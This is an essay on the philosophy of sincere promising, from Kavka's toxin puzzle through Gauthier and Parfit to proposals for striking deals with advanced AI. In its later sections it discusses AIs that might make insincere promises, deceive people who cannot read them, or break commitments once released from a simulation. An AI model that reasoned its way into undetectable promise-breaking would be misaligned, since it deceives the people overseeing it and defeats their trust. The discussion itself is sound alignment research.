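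Suppose you will get a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make you ill for a day. If at midnight you expect to pour the toxin away, you do not intend to drink it. You might resolve to drink it, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness. But you can see that by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will make no difference. You also know that you will see this just as clearly tomorrow.

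The contract rules out the obvious workarounds. You may not hire a hypnotist to implant the intention or arrange to forget the relevant facts. You may not give yourself an outside reason to drink the toxin, for instance by arranging to lose all your assets to a political party you hate, or to be killed, if you don't drink it. You also may not promise someone else that you will drink it. Kavka lists such a promise among the arrangements that would give you enough incentive, which assumes that you care about keeping promises.

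The first of Kavka's two conclusions is that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting, meaning features of the act or its consequences that the agent values. On Kavka's view, you cannot intend to drink the toxin, because you have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. If intentions were commands that people give themselves, you could watch the clock and give the command at midnight. But people cannot intend whatever they like, just as they cannot believe whatever they like.

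Kavka also concludes that reasons for intending can differ from reasons for acting. In the toxin case, the million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink, but you have no reason to drink. People usually judge an intention both by its effects and by whether the intended act is sensible. Here these standards conflict, so your intentions, actions and beliefs cannot all be rational.

The driver in the desert plays the roles of both the billionaire and the scanner. She detects the traveller's intention to pay and rewards it with a lift, and the fare, like the toxin, comes due after the reward. One difference is that the traveller makes a promise. Smith points out that promising to do something makes it obligatory, at least when no weightier consideration opposes it. A dean who promises three new posts to the incoming head of chemistry must provide them, even if the English and history departments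 need them more. The promise therefore gives the traveller a reason to pay that the toxin drinker lacks, but only if the traveller cares about his obligations and not just himself.

### What the obstacle is

People sometimes form an intention for the sake of having it. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* (Rudy-Hiller 2019) gives the example of someone who settles a question early so that she can stop thinking about it and get on with her work. Normally, though, she also has some reason to do what she has decided.

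Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, imagines a man, Ted, who can win the million without having a reason to drink the toxin. Whenever a non-lethal toxin is near Ted, an evil genius makes sure that he drinks it. If he doesn't drink it knowingly, he will mistake it for iced tea or swallow it in his sleep. Ted also never loses an intention except by deliberately giving it up for a reason. When the billionaire makes the offer, Ted reasons that he will be ill anyway, so he may as well drink the toxin on purpose and be paid, and he forms the intention to drink it. The next day he still has no reason to drink, but he has no reason to abandon the intention either, because that would not spare him the illness.

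Mele concludes that Kavka misidentified the obstacle. Ordinary people cannot intend to drink the toxin because they are convinced that they will not even try to drink it. They are convinced of this because they will have no reason to drink it, but the conviction itself is what stops them. Ted lacks this conviction, so he succeeds in forming the intention.

Rudy-Hiller agrees that Ted can win but looks for a deeper explanation by distinguishing reasons that justify an act from motives that explain it. On this account, a person cannot intend a later act if she believes she will have no motive that could explain her doing it on purpose. Ted will have such a motive, although nothing will justify his drinking.

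This matters for promises because motives are much easier to find than justifications. A traveller might think it foolish to pay a driver he will never see again, yet know he would be too ashamed to walk away without paying. He can expect to pay, so he can intend to pay and honestly say so. The students in Jena who gave up €4 to keep their word to a stranger may have had a motive like this. An agent that knows it will have no such motive still faces Kavka's puzzle, and it can mean its promise only if it can come to see keeping the promise as rational.

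### Judging the whole course of action

Gauthier argues that it can. He takes Hume's two farmers and changes the details to remove every ordinary reason for returning a favour. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he does not care about his neighbour.

Suppose that help with a harvest is worth $500 to whoever receives it and costs $200 to whoever gives it. The early farmer's reasoning then runs as follows:

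1. An assurance is worth giving. If his neighbour helps him and he helps her in return, he gains $300, whereas he gains nothing by harvesting alone.
2. It has to be sincere to work. She will help only if she believes he will return the help, and she will believe it only if he means it.
3. To mean it, he must intend to help her and expect that he will.
4. He knows that he is rational. He can therefore expect to help her only if he will have sufficient reason to do so when the time comes.
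5. If he judges that act by itself, he will have sufficient reason not to do it, because it will cost him $200 and gain him nothing. He then cannot give a sincere assurance, and he harvests alone.
6. He should therefore judge the act as part of a whole course of action. The best course he can choose is to give a sincere assurance and honour it, and this gives him sufficient reason to help.

The farmer would do better if he gave a sincere assurance and then broke it, for a gain of $500. Gauthier agrees that this could happen, but nobody can plan it, because a farmer who plans to break his word is not sincere when he gives it.

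Gauthier considers an opponent who says that reasons change their weight over time. Before the harvest, the farmer gives most weight to the value of the whole course of action, and afterwards to the burden of helping. But if he knows this beforehand, he cannot sincerely say that he will help. The opponent then suggests that the farmer should talk himself into the false belief that returning the help is rational. This is roughly Parfit's position, and Gauthier finds nothing inconsistent in it. He objects that it makes rational deliberation defeat its own purpose, when another account of rationality would avoid this.

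An agent need not honour every assurance he gives. Someone who rashly promises to meet a friend "come what may", and then remembers an interview on which his career depends, may rationally miss the meeting. Someone who offers $100 for an object that the owner would have sold for $50 should still pay the $100, because sellers would not deal with a buyer who felt free to cancel any offer he later thought too generous. On Gauthier's test, an agent should honour an assurance if, when the time comes, he expects to do better by honouring it than if he had never given one. The buyer passes if the object is worth at least $100 to him. Parfit's traveller also passes, because losing $1,000 is better for him than being left in the desert.

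By the same reasoning, Gauthier would drink the toxin. Suppose the billionaire allowed you to be strapped to a couch overnight, with a tube in your mouth and a timer that released the toxin the next day. Most people would think a miserable night and a day's illness worth a million dollars. Gauthier argues that making up your mind to drink would be better, since it gets you the same money without the night on the couch.

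When luck is involved, Gauthier's test can leave both farmers worse off. In his example, the early farmer's life rates 5 on some scale without any help, and his neighbour's rates 9. If they help each other, she gets 10, and he has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0. Promising to help whatever happens is worth 6.4 to him on average (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0), more than the 5 he would get alone. But if he is unlucky, helping her will leave him with 0, which is worse than if he had never promised, so by Gauthier's test he should break his word. He knows this in advance, so the only promise he can sincerely make is to help her if he is lucky. That promise is worth 8 to her on average (0.8 × 10), less than the 9 she gets alone, so she declines, and both do worse than if he could have sincerely promised to help whatever happened.

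Gauthier's remedy is to judge such promises as parts of a general policy. Over ten harvests with average luck, a farmer who always kept these promises would total 64, compared with 50 if he never made any. Even after an unlucky harvest, he can still expect to be better off than if he had never adopted the policy. Updateless decision theory does not need this remedy, because an agent following it keeps to the best policy even when it turns out badly. Gauthier once held a similar view but gave it up because it could require an agent to carry out a threat that would ruin him. On his revised view, it is irrational for an agent to carry out a threat if he would lose more by doing so than he had gained from his whole policy of making threats.

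### Whether the farmer would keep his word

Parfit's coconut case tests this limit. Gauthier's revised view still requires the man on the island to refuse the bomber and die if ignoring threats once saved his life. Parfit makes this harder to accept by supposing that rescuers have just landed on the beach, so the man would go free if he gave the bomber a coconut. Parfit grants that loyalty to a past commitment has some appeal for promises, but thinks it makes little sense for threats. Gauthier needs to explain why a past benefit should require the traveller to pay his fare without also requiring the islander to die.

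Parfit's deeper objection is that an advantageous state of mind can have bad side effects. In another example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. While insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. It was rational to take the drug even though it led him to act irrationally. Parfit would likewise say that being trustworthy got the traveller his lift, and that paying is an irrational side effect of being trustworthy. The insane man is not a close parallel to Gauthier's farmer, who deliberates about what to do, but the example still leaves open why a good plan should make each of its parts rational.

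Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that a rational course of action can contain an irrational act. Gauthier calls it rational to intend to drink the toxin and then drink it, because this course turns out better than neither intending to drink nor drinking. Levy argues that, by the same standard, we should compare the act of drinking with the alternative act of pouring the toxin away, and drinking is worse. People who believed that a rational course cannot contain an irrational act would be richer, but a belief can be profitable and false. For example, Parfit imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that only someone called Bertie in a pink bow tie can act rationally.

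Truth is a standard for beliefs that doesn't depend on how people reason, so a useful belief can still be mistaken. Gauthier answers the comparison with belief by denying that single acts have a separate standard of this kind. On his view, the agent aims for his life to go well, and the best way of deliberating is the one that best serves this aim, taking into account the agreements it makes possible. Levy and Parfit think an act does have such a standard, namely whether it is best for the agent when he does it, and neither side has an argument that the other must accept.

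Ordinary life gives Gauthier some support. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, imagines someone who accepts $30 now to mow a neighbour's lawn for the ten weeks she is away. He had no reason to mow it before he agreed, yet few people would call him irrational for mowing it afterwards. Mintoff considers how his intention could make the difference. Perhaps deciding makes him unable to do anything else, like a woman who handcuffs herself to the stove so that she cannot answer the door. But she could be handcuffed without intending to stay, and may be struggling to get free. Perhaps he wants to be someone who sticks to his decisions. Mintoff argues that explanations of these kinds fail, which is a reason to look closely at Gauthier's idea that a commitment is itself a reason. The philosopher Howard Sobel finds this idea no better than magic. People who make such agreements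 also tend to feel guilty about breaking them and to worry about what the neighbours think, so it is hard to be sure that the commitment alone makes mowing rational for them.

The driver wants to know whether the traveller will pay, and has little interest in whether paying is called "rational". MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, raises an objection that bears on this. Gauthier's farmer adopts a way of deliberating because it serves his aims. Once his neighbour has brought in his crops, he can ask again which way of deliberating serves his aims, and it is now the one that lets him leave for Florida. If he would switch, the neighbour can foresee it and will not help him. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem.

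In correspondence with MacIntosh, Gauthier replied that a farmer who would switch back never had the most advantageous way of deliberating, because others would know that his commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but doubts that any way of deliberating can be stable while the farmer's aims stay the same, since those aims will always favour switching back once he has received the help. He proposes that the farmer change his aims so that he cares more about keeping his promise than about what he originally wanted. Returning the help would then be what the farmer most wanted to do. This leaves open whether an agent can change its aims in this way.

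### When the listener cannot tell

Gauthier's argument also assumes that the listener can detect insincerity. The farmer needs to be sincere because, in Gauthier's words, "you are a good judge of sincerity, and I am a poor deceiver". Gauthier acknowledges in a footnote that insincere assurances sometimes work, and he confines the argument to cases where an agent can expect to do better by being sincere. He adds that such cases are common enough to deserve attention.

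Suppose instead that the neighbour believes sincere and insincere farmers equally often. Sincerity then only disadvantages the farmer, as it did the traveller whose driver could not read faces. No one can plan to give a sincere assurance and then break it, but a farmer can coherently plan to give an insincere one and not help, and that is now the best plan available. Judging whole courses of action, as Gauthier recommends, therefore favours lying.

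Gauthier later suggested that even someone who could have got away with insincerity might gain more from being able to promise sincerely than they would lose by keeping their promises. Parfit asks what they would gain. It could be peace of mind and a good conscience, but Parfit doubts that these are enough for Gauthier's purposes, and an agent with different feelings might not value either. Any other reason to mean a promise that nobody can check would have to come from outside this argument.

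Under Gauthier's test, the farmer may be free to break his word even if he gave it sincerely. In its simplest form, the test compares honouring the assurance with having given none, and the farmer passes because gaining $300 is better than harvesting alone. But in its general form, the test compares honouring a commitment with the best he could have done without committing himself. When Gauthier applies it to threats, the alternatives include a bluff. An opaque farmer could have given the same assurance insincerely, and his neighbour would still have believed him, leaving him $500 better off instead of $300. By that comparison, his sincere assurance was foolish, and he may break it. If he can work this out in advance, he will not expect to keep his word, so he cannot sincerely give it unless he has some other motive for keeping it.

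## Reasons to mean a promise when no one can tell

If nobody can tell whether an agent means its promise, the agent can get the same help by lying and give less in return. *Strategy Stealing Argument Against AI Dealmaking*, which considers promises made by people, argues more generally that for any honest way of making deals, there is a deceptive way that looks identical to the other side.

In the discussion of *Honorable AI*, Kaarel argued that some agents would want to mean their promises anyway.

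### The bargain

Kaarel's plan needs an AI that is about as capable as a human, could quickly make itself much more capable, and keeps its promises even in extreme situations. The AI would live in a simulated world. People would tell it, truthfully, that a wider world exists outside, that humanity is about to lose control of it to some other AI, and that they want its help. The AI would promise to spend 1,000 years destroying every attempt to build a general AI, while disturbing human life as little as possible. It would then divide the universe into two roughly equal halves and leave for one of them. In return, people would connect it to the outside world and stop restraining it. If it declined, they would let its world run for a while and then pause that world, for fear that the AI might break out.

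Kaarel calls the plan silly but knows of no better concrete way to make an alien AI that would end the danger from AI.

Dishonest AIs would say "yes" too, so people would have to screen them out before making the offer. People would still need to ask for the promise, because Kaarel expects that most honest AIs would be especially kind to people only because they had promised to be. A sceptic might reply that the AI will see the offer as a rock inscribed with the words "say yes and you get a fortune", and will not feel bound by its answer. Kaarel accepts that some minds would think like this, but considers it part of being honourable not to.

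### Wanting to be able to say it truthfully

Kaarel's argument about motives can be set out in five steps:

1. An agent gains if others know that it will honour fair offers even from those who cannot predict it, because they will then bring it offers.
2. It could announce this falsely. But it also discusses its policies with its own community, and lying about them would damage its ability to think and plan with others.
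3. It therefore wants to make the announcement truthfully.
4. The announcement is true only if the agent really would honour such offers.
5. It therefore wants to be an agent that honours them.

Kaarel stresses that wanting to be such an agent does not make one able to be it.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that lying has drawbacks for the liar. A traveller might tell drivers that he always pays, but tell his friends that he would cheat a driver who couldn't tell whether he would pay. He could then still plan with his friends. Kaarel admits that some agents might get away with this, but hopes that they would not in many natural kinds of community.

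Whether people have reason to mean such a promise depends on how easily news of cheating spreads and how much they stand to gain by it. Suppose a traveller saves an average of $60 a year by cheating drivers, and his friends' trust is worth $5,000 to him. If there is a 2% chance each year that they find out and stop trusting him, cheating costs him an average of $100 a year, so he should be honest, but not if a single betrayal would bring him $1,000,000.

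In Kaarel's plan, the AIs would form their habits without knowing that anyone outside might offer the much larger prize of half the universe. They would have small, everyday reasons to be frank with each other about how they would treat strangers, and little reason to lie.

But an agent can be frank without being honourable, since it can satisfy its community by admitting that it would cheat outsiders. It has a reason to treat outsiders well only if it values their offers, and Kaarel expects most offers to come from within the community. An agent that truthfully promised to deal fairly with its own community, and said nothing about anyone else, would receive nearly as many offers as one that promised to deal fairly with everyone.

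### A driver with a microphone

Kaarel also changes the story of Parfit's hitchhiker a little at a time to argue that it is closer to this situation than it looks.

In the original story, the driver reads the traveller's face as he promises to pay. She might instead read it before either of them has spoken. If he had good reason to pay in the original, he has the same reason now. She might also read it through binoculars, without his knowing she was there, and drive over only if she is fairly sure he would pay.

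Now suppose he talks to himself, honestly and aloud, about what he would do in situations like this one, while the driver listens through a parabolic microphone. If she can predict him as well from his words as from his face, she will make the same decision as before.

Finally, suppose the driver is a less perfect judge. Some travellers might lie even when they seem to be talking only to themselves, but she can usually tell. When she can't, she looks for someone else, because many people are stranded and she may have room for only one. Kaarel thinks people reading the private discussions of a simulated civilisation would be in much the same position.

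The traveller is not opaque in any of these cases. His face reveals his intentions at first, and later his words do. Even the less perfect listener judges his intentions better than chance, so he is translucent to her and does better by being honest if the fare is low enough. Kaarel's sequence does show that an agent may be unreadable when it makes a promise but readable from what it said earlier. The traveller would be opaque only if the microphone's battery died and the driver heard just "I will pay" through the car window. In that case the traveller would again have no selfish reason to mean it.

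The microphone works best on a traveller who doesn't suspect it, because one who did would probably talk about how promptly he pays his debts. But an unsuspecting traveller isn't being frank in order to get a lift, so he must have some other reason, such as wanting to think clearly. Kaarel's AIs, similarly, are frank with each other because they need to plan together.

One commenter on *Honorable AI* suggests that the AI should allow for a decent chance that people can read it, even if everything it knows suggests that they can't. A traveller who is unsure whether the driver can read him has reason to mean his promise if the chance that the driver can is greater than the share of the gain he has promised to give up. By the same threshold, an AI that promised to give up half the universe, and valued both halves equally, would have to think it more than 50% likely that people would catch a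 false promise. If the half it kept gave it nine tenths of what it wanted, a chance just over 10% would be enough.

The AI might also expect others to judge it later. Kaarel points out that it may want to live among others again and be honest with them about its past, and that they might treat it worse if it had broken its promise. Kaarel's "funny example" is that our universe might be a simulation run by someone looking for honourable agents to hire. These possibilities give the AI a reason to keep its word only if it thinks they are likely enough, and the promisee would find it hard to know whether it thinks so.

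### Honest only with those who can check

The forum author TsviBT raised several objections to Kaarel's argument, in comments and in messages that Kaarel published. According to TsviBT, you gain more by being honest with minds that can tell whether you are honest, and being dishonest with the rest.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare such an AI to a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats anyone who looks gullible. In their example, a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart breaks even on average when 80% of the cars work. But if salesmen can tell that she knows nothing about cars, they will offer her the broken ones, and she can no longer infer much about the car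 she is offered from the share of working cars on the forecourt.

Computer programs can follow the same rule. Yudkowsky and Soares describe work at their institute, MIRI, on programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. One program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code is quite different. Another program, PrudentBot, also cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it, but it defects against certain "suckers". These programs gain from cooperating when the other side can check what they will do, but people cannot check what an advanced AI will do.

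Kaarel answers with the argument about truthful announcements, and adds that the bargain doesn't require the AI to be honest with everyone forever. People would ask for the promise while the AI was about as intelligent as they were. Once more advanced, the AI might begin to deceive strangers who couldn't read it, yet keep the promises it had already made. It would be enough for the AI not to lie to others at its own level and not to abandon its commitments later.

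But strangers of equal intelligence often fail to spot each other's lies, and people might find an alien mind even harder to read. Kaarel's reply therefore depends on the AI extending a habit of honesty with its own kind to strangers of similar ability.

TsviBT doubts that it would, because honourable dealing is much easier among human-level agents that are very similar. Such agents might sincerely tell each other that they are honourable in general without revealing much about how they would treat aliens. Another commenter is sceptical of such declarations because people know little about what they will do and often write essays for status. This commenter would run an AI thousands of times, with no memory of earlier trials, to test whether it does what its essays say in other strange situations.

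Kaarel replied to TsviBT that this was more than talk, because Kaarel would at least be honest with aliens who turned out to be simulating our world, even if that meant admitting to being unable to make the promise. The reply seems sincere, but it is a human-level agent's statement about how it would treat aliens, which is the kind of evidence TsviBT distrusts.

TsviBT also doubts that human-level agents can mean a promise to honour offers from anyone, or that they should. A traveller who announces such a promise has to say how he will act in situations he has never imagined. Kaarel replies that the plan does not depend on why an agent is honourable. The reason might be its values, its decision theory or the limits of its intelligence, and Kaarel claims only that such agents are not impossibly rare. TsviBT agrees that they are probably much less rare than AIs that happen to share human values,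 but still thinks they are very hard to make.

### Promises to those whose aims one abhors

TsviBT's most forceful example is the Baby-Eaters, aliens in a story by Yudkowsky who eat their own children and believe this is right. If a Baby-Eater asked for a promise and a trick would certainly work, TsviBT asks, shouldn't you trick it? TsviBT thinks it could be right to act towards such aliens as if you were deeply committed to honour, then go back on some of your commitments after becoming wiser, because reducing baby-eating matters more.

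In a less gruesome version, someone has promised a solar system to an AI that wants only paperclips, and has received the rest of the universe in return. He later realises that he could take the solar system back without losing anything, and that no reasonable agent would blame him. TsviBT asks whether he would still keep the agreement.

Kaarel gave no complete answer, but replied in part that people can commit themselves in different ways. Someone who takes over the family business may come to care about it, and does not ask every year whether running it still pays. An agent that came to care about its promise like this would find TsviBT's question irrelevant. TsviBT called such commitment beautiful, but thought it belonged among friends and had little to do with bargains between strangers. Kaarel also suspected that most aliens' lives would be roughly neutral in value, so that a promise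 to them would mainly use up resources. TsviBT answered that some conflicts are real, and that there may be no agreement that all agents would accept.

TsviBT generally keeps promises and could recall going back on only one major commitment in the past decade, after much thought. The justification was that the people TsviBT would want to cooperate with would still be willing to cooperate if they knew enough. A promisor who sincerely wants to apply this test correctly might break very few promises. But a promisee who cannot tell what the promisor is thinking has to trust him to use the test, and to use it fairly, when he would gain from getting it wrong.

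A general exception for unwise promises causes the same trouble. In *Prices or Bindings?*, a discussion that MinibearRex (2012) opened about an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, one participant did not want to add "unless my future self decides the promise is stupid" to every promise, because oaths would then have too little force. Another thought that someone who makes a stupid promise has to choose between acting stupidly and acting dishonourably.

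Whether people can rely on Kaarel's AI depends on how it sees humanity. Kaarel mostly imagines that the AI would regard its task as a morally neutral chore. An AI that came to see humans the way humans see the Baby-Eaters would have a moral reason to break its promise, as well as a selfish one.

### Commitments that nobody notices

In comments on *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that an agent benefits from a commitment when its observers respond in ways that are good for it. On this view, if no one was watching, the agent does not benefit from acting as it would have wanted to act under observation.

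A puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows the difference. A stranger who can reliably predict people's choices tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, provided she predicted that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), and even a causal decision theorist would make one if it affected her prediction. Now suppose she tells you that the coin has landed tails, and you never had a chance to commit. DiGiovanni thinks that paying would then only cost you money. A reader called interstice replied that sensible agents would commit in advance to a broad policy covering cases they had not foreseen, and would end up poorer if they didn't.

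By DiGiovanni's test, a reputation for paying is useful to the traveller because it changes how drivers treat him, but his private intention has no effect on a driver who can't read him. Kaarel's argument passes the test only if the agent's real policy affects how others treat it. Strangers respond to the agent's announcement whether or not it is true, so the benefit of meaning it must come from the agent's own community, or from outsiders who overhear what the agent says there.

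DiGiovanni also suggests that seriously considering an antisocial act produces the expression that makes others distrust you. If so, a traveller whom others can read does better never to consider cheating, because the thought might show on his face even if he decided to be honest. An opaque traveller can consider cheating without this risk.

### Honour as a human peculiarity

If being honest at one's own expense with people who can't detect lies puts an agent at a disadvantage, it is surprising that humans do it. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this honesty as an evolutionary shortcut. Our ancestors dealt with the same people repeatedly, so they benefited from a reputation for keeping promises. But those benefits lay in the distant future, and a general distaste for lying and cheating was easier to evolve than a tendency to keep promises only when one's reputation was at stake. People therefore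 keep some promises that bring them no benefit, and a few have even preferred death to dishonour.

They compare honour with curiosity. Any capable AI will have to investigate things it does not understand, but it need not feel the curiosity that makes people enjoy murder mysteries. It may likewise find ways to make useful agreements without anything like a sense of honour. Training might give an AI some preference connected with promises, but they expect it to be a strange one, as loosely related to keeping promises as a taste for ice cream is to having children.

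Yudkowsky and Soares note that even among humans, not every known culture has expected people to keep promises to strangers and foreigners. European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. The East India Company helped Mir Jafar become ruler of Bengal, but soon became the effective ruler itself. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that other rulers have rewarded even foreign supporters generously.

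This is a good reason not to assume that an unfamiliar mind is honourable, but it doesn't show how rare honour is. One commenter on *Honorable AI* thinks Kaarel's estimate is far too low, and puts the share of honourable creatures between one in a thousand and one in ten million. Many intelligent species may be able to read each other much better than humans can, for example because their minds are simple compared with their social skills. If ants became as intelligent as people, an ant might also cooperate with a stranger so that the stranger would think well of its colony.

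But the commenter's estimate supports Kaarel's plan only if it is common for creatures that have always been able to read each other to stay honest when they can't be read. They might have formed a fixed habit of honesty, as evolution seems to have given people a fixed distaste for cheating. Or they might never have needed such a habit, and might start lying as soon as they met someone who couldn't catch them.

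How honour originated also does not affect whether a particular promisor has it. A traveller who would be ashamed to cheat has a reason to pay, even if his shame evolved as a shortcut.

### Reasons that need no detection

A promisor may dislike breaking his word for its own sake. Hoffman's *The Quaker and the Parselmouth* describes this as assigning a cost to breaking one's word. No one can guarantee that he will keep a promise, since someone who promises to take out the rubbish tomorrow may be hit by a truck first. But people who strongly dislike breaking their word behave as though they would be heavily punished for it. They check more carefully whether they can keep a promise before they make it, and they add qualifications.

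Suppose that breaking his word would trouble the traveller as much as losing $150, and that a driver who cannot read faces stops for 60% of travellers. With a $100 fare and a rescue worth $1,000, the traveller can expect $540 if he pays (0.6 × $900) and $510 if he cheats (0.6 × $850), so he does better by paying. Whatever the driver's skill at reading faces, the traveller has a reason to pay whenever cheating would trouble him more than losing the fare. With a fare of $300, he would do better to cheat. A promisee who relies on such feelings should therefore worry more about large promises than about small ones.

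Some people hold that nothing could justify breaking their word. In his essay, Yudkowsky considers a confessor who learns in confidence that someone plans to wipe out humanity with a biological weapon, and asks whether the confessor may break his word to prevent it. In the 2012 discussion, a reader called DanielLC argued that Yudkowsky would be willing to break his word to save the world, and would keep it only because that policy had the best chance of saving the world, since the plotter would confide only in someone he expected to keep quiet. On this view, honour is just updateless calculation, and it would give a confessor whom nobody could predict no reason to keep his word, because plotters would be just as likely to confide in him if he planned to go to the police.

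Kaarel, by contrast, described feeling "extremely bad about lying" in the exchange with TsviBT, and feeling bad even about working out when to lie. Someone who refuses to work that out will not discover, once he has reached town, that cheating would benefit him this time. He will also miss occasions when a lie would do a great deal of good, as TsviBT thinks it would with the Baby-Eaters. Kaarel allows for lies in some very extreme circumstances, provided that the bargain in question is not one of them.

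Such a person must also never confuse himself or forget a fact on purpose so that he can later say something false without technically lying. One commenter thought anyone can choose never to say what he knows is false, but was less sure this further rule is easy to follow.

Honesty of this kind can give an agent a selfish reason to mean a promise. A traveller who won't lie can only give a truthful "yes" or a truthful "no". If he says "no", he gets nothing. If he can make himself someone who will pay, he can say "yes" and expect $540 with the same driver. A liar could expect $600, but this traveller has ruled out lying. His own honesty gives him the reason to mean his promise that the driver's skill gives him in Parfit's story. Kaarel describes this as a natural way for an AI to become honourable, and points out that it works even if the AI is honest only with those of about its own intelligence.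 However, the agent must be able to become someone who will keep the promise, and many honest agents may lack that ability.

### What the promisor owes

A promisor may also keep a promise because he owes it to the promisee. Kaarel wonders whether Immanuel Kant would have kept a promise to aliens. Kant's example was a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he can't. Kant objected that the lender could not possibly agree to such treatment, which is just as true if the lender never discovers the lie.

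Yudkowsky and Soares hold a similar view about how people should treat AIs. In 2024, some users found that ChatGPT gave more thorough answers if they promised it $2,000, which they had no intention of paying. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is wrong, although they doubt that ChatGPT is sentient. They think agents that can talk to each other owe each other fair dealing, and they point out that people would not want aliens to betray them for lacking some quality that only the aliens cared about. They predict that advanced AIs will break their promises, and they think people should therefore avoid making such deals rather than make them and break their word first.

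People who take the duty to mean their promises seriously are especially careful with someone who can't check, whereas a self-interested promisor sees a chance to take advantage of her. One of Kaarel's commenters asks whether otherwise trustworthy adults keep their promises to children. Many do, even when the child is two and unlikely to notice a broken promise, so fear of being caught is a poor explanation.

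The sense of duty seems to depend partly on contact between the two sides. *Bare Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2010), a later experiment cited in the same discussion, found that people were more generous after making a promise in their own words, but not after making a bare promise, which was like ticking a box. Other studies the commenter mentions found that video worked better than text, and that it helped if the person promising knew more about the other person or had become friendly with them. If AIs were like people in this respect, a long conversation would be a better way to ask for a promise than a form, but the conversation would also give a dishonest AI more opportunity to seem sincere.

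### Unfair and extorted promises

A person who never lies and always keeps his word is a tempting target for extortion. Kaarel imagines a kidnapper who forces someone at gunpoint to promise half of his future earnings to a criminal organisation. If the victim reasons only that a truthful "yes" is better for him than a truthful "no", he will say "yes" and pay for the rest of his life. Kaarel proposes choosing a policy before any particular situation arises. The agent then rejects unfair deals, even when accepting one would leave it better off at that moment, so that others have no reason to threaten it.

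This remedy also depends on what others can see. Suppose a kidnapping costs the kidnapper $1,000 in effort and risk, and he demands a promise of $10,000. He profits if more than 10% of his victims pay. If he could tell who would refuse, he would leave those people alone. If he can't, he kidnaps them as often as anyone else, and a victim who refuses on principle bears the consequences without deterring anyone. Refusal protects people only if it is a policy common enough to affect the kidnapper's profits.

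The opaque victim might prefer to promise the money and then not pay. Many people would think this permissible, but allowing it weakens his promises to everyone else, who would need to know both that he was honest and that he considered their terms fair. If he openly refuses unfair deals, they learn more from his "yes" than they would if he sometimes said it to escape.

The two sides may also disagree about what is fair. A common proposal is to make fair demands and reject unfair ones, with a higher chance of rejection the more unfair they are. Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000, the traveller thinks $500 is a fair price, and the driver demands $800. If the traveller accepts that demand 60% of the time, the driver can expect only $480, so she would do better to ask for $500. But DiGiovanni points out that the driver may not adjust, because she may have settled on $800 before she knew the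 traveller's policy, expecting most travellers to give in. He will then sometimes be left in the desert.

Yudkowsky has suggested that each side should also accept a series of less favourable deals, arranged so that the other side gains nothing by demanding more. For example, a player whose ideal deal is worth 100 to each side might also accept one worth 98 to itself and 99 to the other, and then one worth 96 to itself and 98 to the other. Two players with different ideas of fairness could then agree on a deal somewhere between their ideals. DiGiovanni replies that a player who confidently expects the other to back down may refuse to take part.

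Kaarel's own bargain is a difficult case because people would be responsible for pausing the AI's world, whereas Parfit's driver did not cause the traveller's breakdown. Kaarel replies that the people making the offer would not be the ones racing to build dangerous AIs, that half the universe is a generous reward, and that the AI could try to renegotiate. A harsher part of the arrangement is that people would put the offer to a copy of the AI and delete the copy if it said "no", while the original carried on with its life. Kaarel accepts that those running the project would be to blame for this, and suggests either choosing an AI that doesn't mind having temporary copies made of it or letting the copy live out its life.

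An AI that felt coerced might think it was entitled to say "yes" without meaning it. Kaarel believes that some agents would not lie even to someone who had put them in a bad position, but worries that these agents might refuse the bargain. The people making the offer would then be left with the candidates that were willing to lie under pressure.

Trying to get better terms could have a similar effect. Kaarel considers Matt MacDermott's idea of asking several AIs to bid for the contract. But the best bid is likely to come from an AI that doesn't intend to keep its promise, just as a traveller who offers $5,000 without haggling probably doesn't intend to pay.

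One commenter suggests that the AI promise a fair division and work out what that is later, when it understands the situation better. If it concluded that humanity would almost certainly have perished without its help, it might keep 99% of the universe. If the danger turned out to have been slight, it might keep 1%. Neither side would have to guess at fair terms in advance, but the AI would be deciding how much to give humanity when nobody could force it to give anything.

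## Changing oneself into someone who will keep the promise

An honest traveller who foresees that he would keep the money has to tell the driver "no" and spend the night in the desert. Before he can truthfully say "yes", he has to become someone who will pay. *Honorable AI* calls the power to do this commitment ability. Kaarel defines an agent with this ability as one that can turn itself, when it wants to, into someone who will do any given thing it could do, and can tell, without deluding itself, whether it has succeeded.

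If the traveller never lies and would rather pay than stay in the desert, he can use this ability in three steps:

1. He changes himself into someone who will pay.
2. He checks that the change has worked.
3. He says "yes", the driver takes him to town, and he pays her.

The change has to come before the answer, and in Kaarel's plan people would give the AI time to change itself before it replied.

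Kaarel thinks never lying is easy for anyone who wants to be like that. The ability to commit is harder to attain and probably less common, though Kaarel believes some people have it and others could train themselves to have it.

### Checking that the change has worked

The second part of the definition matters as much to the driver as the first. Suppose that 60% of the travellers who try to change succeed, and that each can judge with 90% accuracy whether he has. Out of a hundred, 54 succeed and know it, while 4 fail but think they have succeeded. So 58 say "yes", and 93% of those pay. If they couldn't judge their own success and all assumed they had succeeded, only 60% would pay. But accurate judgement cannot fully make up for a low chance of changing. If only 10% succeeded, then with the same accuracy only half of those who said "yes" would pay.

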